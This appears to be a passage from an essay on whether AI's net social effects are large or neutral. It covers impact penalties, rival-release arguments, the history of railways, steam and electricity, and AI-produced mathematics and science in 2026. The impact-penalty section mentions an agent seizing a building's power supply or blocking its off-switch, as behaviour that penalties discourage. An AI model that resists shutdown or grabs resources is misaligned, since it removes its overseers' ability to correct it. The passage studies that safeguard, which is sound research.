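Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures the system's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*. To see why, suppose *μ* is 1 and an AI system can make either 100 paperclips with an impact of 2 or a million paperclips with an impact of 500,000. If each paperclip adds one point to *u*, the first plan scores 98 and the second scores 500,000, so the system chooses the second. If *u* can't exceed 100, the second plan scores −499,900 and the system chooses the first.

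Armstrong and Levinstein measure *R* against a world in which the system was never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the signal that starts the system has a tiny chance of failing to arrive. The system then compares the likely future if the signal arrives with the likely future if it doesn't. One version describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The variables don't need to matter to the designers, but they must be so varied that no system could take over the world without disturbing at least one of them.

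Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because almost any action eventually changes almost everything. In their example, an AI system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because of the apricots, and Alice wins narrowly. Serving the apricots had a large effect, but the system could not have predicted it, so they don't count the action as high impact.

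A system that perfectly obeyed a rule against large changes might be useless, since curing cancer is also a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein propose deliberate loopholes for effects that people want. Such loopholes are easier to specify for one well-defined task than for a general-purpose system whose users want thousands of different things. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field's proposals and still found low impact hard to define formally, especially in a form engineers could build into an AI system.

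### A penalty for gaining or losing options

Later researchers tried to avoid listing features of the world. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability. For each state of its surroundings, the agent (the AI system that acts) compares how easily it can reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. A robot that moves a chair loses little, because it can move the chair back, but a robot that smashes a vase can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole.

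Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best at that goal. Writing *a*₀ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is:

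penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over all auxiliary goals of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus *λ* × penalty / scale, where *λ* sets how cautious it is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one possible scale, the size of the *Q* values for doing nothing. Dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units the designers chose for the auxiliary goals.

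Suppose a cleaning robot must cross a room with a vase in the way. Its auxiliary goals are to arrange flowers, reach the charger and fetch a book. If it does nothing, it can still earn 10, 6 and 4 on these goals (the figures are invented), so the scale is their sum, 20.

| Action | Task reward | *Q* for flowers, charger, book | Penalty | Penalty / scale | Score if *λ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
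| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 5 | 0, 7, 4 | 11 | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Go round it | 4 | 9, 6, 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.8 |

With no penalty, the robot would smash the vase to gain one extra point. It goes around the vase when *λ* is 4, or any other value between 2 and 80. Below 2, the penalty is too small to stop the robot from smashing the vase. Above 80, the robot does nothing, because the penalty for even the small change caused by going around is larger than the reward for the task.

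The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. Breaking the vase adds 10 to the robot's penalty for the loss on the flower goal, and 1 more because the robot is now slightly better placed to reach the charger. The penalty includes gains in order to discourage actions such as seizing control of the building's power supply, which would make an agent better at nearly every goal. It also discourages an agent from blocking its off-switch. An agent can't pursue any goal once someone has switched it off, so blocking the switch would greatly change its ability to pursue almost all of them. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that agents with this penalty were significantly easier to correct.

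The auxiliary goals don't have to be good ones. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner reports that even randomly generated goals made agents behave cautiously while still doing their task. Designers might therefore get some protection without writing down everything people care about. But his tests used simple simulated environments, where an agent can learn its *Q* values by practice, and nobody can calculate those values for an agent that sends emails and signs contracts.

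*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses part of this problem. It allows arbitrary scores in place of *Q* values and adjusts *λ* while the system is running. The adjustment relies on conformal methods, statistical techniques that use past errors to keep a future error rate near a chosen level. This provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The approach is in principle more suitable for language models, because designers could use any measure of how risky an action looks.

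### Small actions, many users

A guaranteed maximum rate of harm limits harm per action, but not total harm. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and a system gives 10 million answers a day, 1,000 of them are harmful. The guarantee would still hold if use grew a hundredfold and the daily number of harmful answers rose to 100,000.

A penalty based on the system's own options can also miss the effects of advice, which matters when giving advice is the system's main use. If a chatbot tells a student to study law rather than nursing, this hardly changes what the chatbot could achieve afterwards, so the penalty is close to zero, even though the student's life may change a good deal. If a million students get similar advice, the country may end up short of nurses, although no single answer broke any limit.

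Armstrong and Levinstein's election example shows that small effects add up to much more when they point the same way. Suppose an AI system advises a million voters and changes the vote of 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If each is equally likely to switch in either direction, most of the switches cancel, and the margin between the two candidates typically moves by about 200 votes. If all 10,000 switch to the same candidate, it moves by 20,000. The system has the same influence on the average voter in both cases. But the developer could have predicted and measured a consistent tilt, unlike the effect of the lucky breakfast.

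A designer could in principle count everything users do with the answers as part of the system's impact. The penalty would then apply to benefits too, because a chemist who develops a drug with the system's help changes the world far more than one who gets no help. Limits on side effects can usefully make an agent less likely to smash vases or resist correction, but they cannot keep the effect on society small while millions of people use the system because they want to change something.

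### If a rival would release it anyway

A developer may grant all this and still say that its own effect is close to zero, because if it held a system back, a competitor would release an equivalent. Let *p* be the probability that this happens. The expected effect of a release is then:

(1 − *p*) × full effect + *p* × (effect on timing + effect on standards)

The argument works only if *p* is very close to 1. Suppose a system would do 1,000 units of net harm, and its developer is 95% sure that a rival would release the same thing (*p* = 0.95). The developer is still responsible for 5% of the harm, an expected 50 units. Developers also have an interest in overestimating *p*, and their own decisions can affect it. A rival may rush out a system only because the first company released one.

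When a rival does follow, how much a release changes the timing depends on how far behind the rival is. The November releases by Anthropic and OpenAI were eight days apart. If a system does 10 units of net harm a month, releasing it eight days early adds less than 3 units of harm, and releasing it a year early adds 120. If it does 10 units of net good a month instead, an early release adds benefit, and a year's delay forgoes 120 units of it.

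The relevant rival may be an open model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If open models match a dangerous ability six months after the first company develops it, keeping that ability private delays wider access by at most six months. In cybersecurity, that delay could be valuable because defenders with early access can fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. An open model is also harder to control than a closed one, because nobody can recall the copies once it is released and people who run it themselves can remove its safeguards.

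A company's effect on standards can last longer than its effect on timing. Suppose its users suffer 3 units of harm a month, and would suffer 5 with a rival whose safeguards are weaker. By staying in the market, the company prevents 2 units a month, or 120 over five years. Companies that warn about AI while building it often defend themselves this way. But if the company's presence also intensifies competition, and a system that does 10 units of harm a month arrives a year earlier as a result, the extra 120 units cancel the benefit of five years of better safeguards. The defence depends on both figures, and a company can measure its own safeguards more easily than the pressure it puts on others.

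The philosopher Derek Parfit found a more basic flaw in this kind of reasoning. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed someone. Parfit concluded that people should also ask what they do together with others. The same applies to AI companies that each justify their actions by pointing to the others. An enforceable agreement binding them all would lower *p* for each, and a company that broke it would be responsible for nearly the full effect.

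## What earlier general-purpose technologies did

Some older technologies have had a century or more to affect society, so they offer a test of whether broad use brings large net effects. Clarke and Whittlestone write that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity have tended to have outsized effects. Economic historians' estimates of those effects can differ by a factor of ten, even for a single technology.

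### Railways

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer Americans would have been in 1890 without railways. His baseline was an economy that moved the same goods by river, canal and wagon. He called the extra cost of doing so the railways' "social saving":

social saving = freight carried × (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton by rail)

If sending a ton by rail cost $1 and by other means $1.50, each ton sent by rail saved the country 50 cents. Fogel estimated that such savings totaled 2.7% of output, a small share for a technology that many historians had thought indispensable. He believed his method, if anything, overstated the railways' benefit, because people facing higher prices would have shipped less.

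*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) used a different method from Fogel's. It estimated how much value farmland would have lost without railways, based on each county's "market access", roughly how cheaply its producers could reach buyers elsewhere. The estimated loss was equal to 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's figure.

Both earlier estimates assumed that the last dollar a business spends on labour or materials produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped that assumption in *Growth Off the Rails* and found much larger effects. Census records suggest that manufacturers spent only about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue, possibly because high markups and trouble borrowing kept them too small. On those figures, a factory that closes for lack of cheap transport frees 80 cents of inputs for every dollar of output lost.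 If nobody puts those inputs to better use, the country loses 20 cents on top of the higher cost of transport.

Without railways, the loss of production would have depended on how many people lived in the United States. Immigration was heavy at the time, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried several assumptions about the population.

| US population in 1890 without railways | Loss of national productivity | Loss of workers' real wages |
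|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |

With an unchanged population, productivity falls least but workers lose most, because the same number of people have to crowd into the places that boats can reach. In the bottom row, people leave or stay away until wages recover. Some of them would have worked in Europe, so part of the American loss would have been a gain for other countries. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the actual effect would have been between those in the top and bottom rows.

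Their figures leave out the direct cost of transport, so they add Fogel's 2.7%. Even with an unchanged population, this brings the total to 8.2%, three times his estimate. The margin of error around the 26.7% runs from 24.7% to 26.9%, but it covers only uncertainty in the factory data. If inputs outside manufacturing were worth no more than they cost, the estimate would fall to 16.5%. The choice of substitute for the railways matters less. Fogel suggested that Americans might have dug more canals, but these would have reduced the loss only from 26.7% to 23.5%.

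The dispute bears on Acemoglu's forecast for AI because he, like Fogel, counts only cost savings and leaves out any gain from other businesses growing towards a more efficient size. Hornbeck and Rotemberg report that American businesses are about as far from that size today as they were in the railway era. If AI had the same threefold effect that railways had with population held constant, Acemoglu's ten-year gain would rise from 0.66% to about 2%. But railways raised productivity by drawing more workers and materials into production, so an AI system that lets a firm make the same goods with fewer people would not bring that extra gain.

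None of these estimates subtracts the harms. Railways also carried settlers and soldiers to land that the US government took from Native Americans, and a method based on land values counts the rising price of that land as a benefit.

### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. For steam in Britain, the calculation is roughly:

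contribution to growth = steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker + savings from cheaper steam power

Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam engines in mines and factories earned 1.2% of national income, and their horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper power added 0.06 and railways 0.26, for a total of 0.38. The last column of the table compounds Crafts's yearly figures.

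| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, per year | Total gain since 1760 by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points | 1.0% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points | 5% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 points | 13% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 points | 23% |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Sixty years later, an observer could reasonably have concluded that steam was a case of small-effect neutrality. Steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power, at 160,000 horsepower each, and had raised output per worker by about 1%. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned too much coal to be worth buying for many purposes. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century could do with 5. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, and engineers put much more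 effort into them after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel.

Steam also spread slowly across the economy. In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services hardly used any. Even at its peak, steam added less to yearly growth than the 0.68 percentage points that information technology added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

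Crafts warns that growth accounting doesn't show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. Without railways to build, investors would have put some of their money into something else, so the 23% may be too high. It may also be too low, because it leaves out steam's indirect benefits to businesses, such as the chance to cluster in large cities. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards.

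### Electricity

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread widely with little visible effect on productivity. David (1990) responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* by comparing computers to electric power, which had also taken decades to change how factories worked.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed over those decades. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines. The shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn the same shafts, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The power was cleaner and steadier, but the factory was otherwise much the same. Later, owners gave each group of machines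 its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine. They could then place machines wherever the work required and run only the ones they needed.

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, and by 1929 they made up 78% of the power capacity for driving machines. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Most of the acceleration came in the 1920s, when output per hour rose by 72%. Assembly lines spread in the same period and account for some of the gain. But they also depended on being able to put a motor anywhere, so their contribution can't be cleanly separated from electricity's.

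Part of the delay in adopting electricity was sensible. The engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for businesses that needed little power, while large plants still did better with their own engines. An owner who waited did not necessarily misunderstand the technology, and the same may be true of firms that now find the best AI models too expensive for routine work.

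According to Crafts, electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, compared with a lag of about 80 years for steam. The lag was shorter still for information technology, but three technologies are too few to predict how long AI will take.

### Printing

National growth figures don't exist for the fifteenth century, so the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared cities instead. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), he found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. They had not been growing faster beforehand. Printers might still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed his press around 1450. Presses spread outwards from Mainz, and cities near it had little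 other reason to start growing faster at that time.

This is good evidence that presses helped the cities that had them, but weaker evidence about Europe as a whole. Suppose 1,000 people move from a city of 10,000 without a press to a city of 10,000 with one. The first city shrinks by 10% and the second grows by 10%, but their total population stays the same. Hornbeck and Rotemberg faced the same difficulty with railways, so they needed a model of the national economy as well as a comparison of counties.

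City growth is also weak evidence of whether printing was good on balance. Presses produced textbooks and manuals for merchants, but also the pamphlets of the Reformation, which preceded more than a century of religious wars, and a popular handbook for prosecuting witches. Historians can count the editions, but nobody has a convincing way to estimate how many of the deaths in those wars and witch trials would have happened without print.

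### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

A technology can raise output for decades before most workers' wages rise much. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The average worker in 1900 therefore earned about two and a half times as much as in 1780 (1.12 × 2.23), but most of that gain came after the people who started work in 1780 had died.

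England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries population growth had often pushed wages down. Compared with a Britain that had just as many people but no new machines, even the 12% may have been quite a good result for workers. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the period is not a precedent for a general-purpose technology doing major harm to workers' living standards. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* summarises his finding that earlier revolutions changed the mix of work rather than causing a massive fall in employment.

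That is reassuring about averages, but some workers fared much worse, such as the handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as factories took over their work. The pause is also weak evidence about the effects of steam in particular. On Crafts's own figures, steam had raised output per worker by only about 1% by 1830, so it can't have caused much of the growth in output or of the gap between output and wages. Other inventions, especially in cotton spinning, contributed more to both.

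### Farming

The change from hunting and gathering to farming, which began more than 10,000 years ago, is the hardest case to judge. Farming fed far more people, and world population grew from a few million to perhaps 200 million by the first century AD. Yet in many places the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of earlier foragers and show more tooth decay and more signs of infection and poor nutrition. In a 1987 essay, the scientist Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". One of his examples was Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois used by people who took up intensive maize farming in about 1150. Researchers estimated that their life expectancy at birth fell from 26 to 19 years.

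Skeletons can mislead, however. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues pointed out that a disease usually takes time to mark bone. Someone who died quickly leaves a healthy-looking skeleton, while a damaged one may belong to a person strong enough to live with the disease for years. A growing population also has more children, and so more young skeletons in its cemeteries, even if chances of survival haven't changed. These problems weaken the case that early farmers were less healthy but don't refute it, because farmers in many regions were also shorter, and tooth decay is unlikely to indicate good health.

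Even if Diamond was right about health, whether farming was good overall depends on whether extra lives count as a benefit. Suppose 5 million hunter-gatherers each had a welfare of 10, and 200 million farmers each had 7. Average welfare would have fallen by 30%, while total welfare would have risen from 50 million to 1.4 billion. Farming would therefore count as a large loss if we judge by average welfare but a large gain if we judge by the total.

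Whether a technology seems good or bad also depends on when people judge it. Farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and people in rich countries are now much healthier than any hunter-gatherers were. People could reasonably have judged farming bad in 5000 BC and could reasonably judge it good today. But the early farmers who were harmed by the change received none of the later benefits, and nobody could ever compensate them.

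### How technologies get onto the list

Steam, electricity and printing may be a misleading sample, because people usually call a technology general-purpose after it has succeeded. The definition includes wide use, which nobody can check when a technology is new.

Suppose 20 inventions once looked equally promising and five of them transformed society. Historians who study only those five will find large effects every time, even though just a quarter of the promising inventions had them. Nuclear power once looked promising in this way. In the 1950s engineers hoped that reactors would run aircraft and even cars, but today reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity and power some submarines and ships.

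The list of past general-purpose technologies includes only successes, which makes AI's prospects look more certain than they are. This problem is less serious for AI than it would have been in 2015, because many candidate technologies fail when hardly anyone adopts them, and generative AI already has a great many users. But wide use doesn't guarantee a large effect on output, so the problem remains.

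### Narrow technologies with extreme stakes

A technology doesn't need to be general-purpose to threaten an extreme outcome or bring a very good one. Nuclear weapons have one purpose and have rarely been used, but two of them killed more than 100,000 people in August 1945. In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccine with no other major use eliminated it.

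Nuclear weapons also show why a technology's effect so far can be a poor guide to the harm it could do. No country has used one in war since 1945, and some historians believe that fear of them prevented a third world war. If that is right, their net effect so far may have been good, but a single day of nuclear war could reverse it. The same would be true of an AI system that reliably helped people engineer pathogens, even if it could do nothing else.

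### Whether AI breaks the pattern

These cases give limited support to the extremes thesis. Broad technologies eventually had large effects, but their yearly effects were moderate and the gains took decades to arrive. Whether people were better off often depended on who they were and when they lived. None of the technologies settled into a lasting balance between benefits and harms, so offsetting neutrality looks more temporary than permanent.

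Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues from history that general-purpose technologies typically bring broad economic, military and political change, but very gradually and at different times in different places. He adds that the usual comparisons would fail if AI replaced human labour in most kinds of work. The closest parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Early generations in those two revolutions had the most reason to doubt that they had gained.

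A defender of the extremes thesis can reply that no earlier technology could do research. Printing spread ideas and computers tested them, but people still had to come up with them. Crafts (2021) argues that the most important feature of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it may make research more productive. An IMF magazine article (2025) likewise describes AI as probably a general-purpose technology and also a new method of invention.

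The reply is strongest where ignorance caused the delay. Crafts blames much of steam's 80-year lag on the primitive state of science, and an AI system that could have worked out the theory of heat in 1780 might have saved decades. It would have helped less with electrifying factories, because engineers already understood motors well by the 1890s. One of them, H. C. Spaulding, was then urging manufacturers to give each group of machines its own motor. Most of the remaining work was rebuilding factories that still ran well enough on shafts and belts.

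## Measured effects on mathematics and science

By late 2026, AI systems were producing research of their own, but this alone doesn't show that society has gained from it. A paper adds to knowledge only if it is correct and other researchers can use it, and knowledge improves lives only after someone turns it into a treatment, a product or a better decision. Outside the AI companies' research on their own models, there is plenty of evidence that AI has increased the number of papers, some evidence that it has added to knowledge, and very little that it has improved lives.

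### What AI had proved by December 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented proofs generated by an AI system, including solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten solutions could have come from ten attempts or a thousand, so readers can't tell how reliable the system is.

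OpenAI gave more detail on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems.

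The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with problems is probably higher, since experts had read only some of the papers.

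Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel follows fixed rules, unlike the statistical models that write the proofs. Programmers have written several independent versions of it, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but he worries most about the majority that have no Lean proof.

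A valid Lean proof can still mislead readers if it doesn't match the written proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but mathematicians who work through the paper are studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

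On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four ways volunteers had checked it by the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

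That settles whether the hypothesis is true, but at first nobody could explain why. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages and admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Fields medallist Terence Tao, who said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. The column also recalls the 1994 essay in which William Thurston, another Fields medallist, judged mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly, not by the number of theorems.

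By that standard the proof's value can still grow. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, published on 2 December, reports that people had cut the code to 300,000 lines or fewer and that Fields medallists were starting to follow the argument. The proof also added some knowledge immediately, because mathematicians had spent decades proving results that depended on the hypothesis being true. Kit Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of these results no longer depend on an assumption. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, though, so the proof mostly made them more certain of what they already expected to be true.

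Other researchers' use of a result is a more practical sign of new knowledge. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical complications from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). But nobody had finished checking the proof, and Kim wasn't sure that anyone understood it. If it turns out to be wrong, he will have to deal with those complications again.

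Some of the claims look much weaker. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, "exists" in the strict mathematical sense. The company gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of physicists, who withheld it for about a month. After its release, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had advertised part of the work as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction has no Higgs field. He also saw few of the new ideas that the problem needs. Woit had looked through the manuscript without checking it line by line, but a missing Higgs field is easy to notice without such a check.

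Checking this work takes time that mathematicians would otherwise spend on their own research. A count of 722 manuscripts doesn't account for that time, most of which comes from people outside the company.

### From a theorem to its uses

The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that no discovery of his was likely to make, "for good or ill, the least difference to the amenity of the world". He also thought nobody would find a military use for number theory for many years. In effect, he was claiming that his subject was neutral because its effects were small.

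In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used number theory to build RSA, a form of public-key encryption. Anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the owner of a matching private key can unlock it. A toy version shows how it works:

1. The owner picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3.
2. To send the number 4, someone raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the locked message.
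3. The owner raises 31 to the power 7, the private key, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4 again.

Anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate the private key. Splitting 33 into 3 and 11 is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer split a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time. The encryption relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, more than two centuries before anyone used it this way. Proving the theorem sooner would hardly have brought this use forward, because few people needed such a system until they sent private data between computers.

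Hardy was wrong about the size of the effect, which has been both good and bad. Public-key encryption protects bank payments and private messages, but it also lets criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment for the key. Most people would probably judge the net effect good, but nobody could have deduced that from Euler's theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis may also have uses that nobody foresees, but proving it changes little for now, partly because engineers don't usually wait for proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers whose reliability depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that Alpöge says his method also proves. For the 1,024-bit primes in a common type of RSA key, the generalised hypothesis guarantees a correct answer after about a million trials. Software typically runs a few dozen random trials instead. With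 40 trials, the chance of accepting a number that isn't prime is less than one in 10²⁴, so the guarantee adds almost nothing in practice. A proof of the hypothesis also doesn't let anyone break RSA, as Vesti.bg's *Claude и загадката на Риман* explains.

Yates compares the proof's practical importance to that of understanding the atom before nuclear power existed. The comparison gives good reason to expect a large effect eventually, but less reason to expect a beneficial one, because the same physics led to nuclear weapons.

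Harm can come faster than benefit when the mathematics concerns encryption already in use. An attacker can exploit a practical weakness as soon as they know of it, while replacing a cipher in every bank and phone takes years. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 running Claude to look for cryptographic weaknesses and found some. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography, the basis of several newer encryption methods, among the fields in which OpenAI claims new results. It also says that AI's mathematical skill could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but those benefits are still a forecast.

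### Protein structures and new drugs

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is the best evidence that AI has produced knowledge other scientists use. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted structures, which anyone can use for free.

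In *AI in Science* (2025), the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, compared researchers who used AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. Google DeepMind supported the work. The AlphaFold users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and these were more likely to differ from known structures. Predictions can help experiments succeed because researchers often need a rough model of a protein before they can interpret their X-ray data. So AlphaFold seems to have increased laboratory work instead of replacing it.

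The Innovation Growth Lab also found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold. This is evidence that medical researchers are interested in the work, but it doesn't show that patients are healthier. If 2% of papers usually received a clinical citation, doubling that share would still leave 96% without one. Scientists who adopt a new tool early may also be more ambitious or better funded than their colleagues, and comparing the two groups can't fully account for that difference.

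Few drugs designed with AI have reached clinical trials, which are needed to show whether they help patients. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues report a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo. But only about 18 patients took each dose, the trial mainly tested safety, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap, so a larger trial could either confirm the benefit or find none.

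Scientists also dispute how much credit AI deserves for some discoveries. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to find an enzyme system new to science. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

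The size of AI's effect depends on how much Claude contributed, though the enzymes are just as useful whoever found them. Claude may have brought the result forward by only a few months, or it may have supplied something essential that the Copenhagen group had missed. A company that announces a discovery has little reason to look for evidence that its contribution was small.

### More papers, narrower topics

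In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers across the natural sciences used AI methods, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

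Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and comparing how widely equal-sized samples spread out. Papers that used AI covered a 4.6% smaller range than papers that did not. Later papers that built on the same AI work also engaged with each other 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists to topics with plenty of data, where the tools work best.

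The gains in papers and citations are much larger than the loss of range, but they can't all be attributed to AI. A scientist with a large laboratory, good students and a big computing budget is more likely to use AI, but would publish more than average without it. The 4.6% reduction in spread on a map of papers is modest, and it doesn't mean that 4.6% of topics have disappeared. The narrowing could still matter if an important discovery lies in a neglected area where data are scarce. Narrowing isn't inevitable, since AlphaFold's users moved towards less familiar proteins.

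Most of the AI in those papers analysed data. Researchers also use language models to help write papers. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million manuscripts posted between 2018 and mid-2024 on three websites where researchers share work before peer review. To find authors who had started using a language model, the team compared the wording of abstracts with human-written and AI-written examples. They then tracked how much those authors posted before and after they started, and compared them with similar authors who hadn't.

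| Main fields of the website | Increase in manuscripts per adopter |
|---|---|
| Physics, mathematics and computer science | 36% |
| Biology | 53% |
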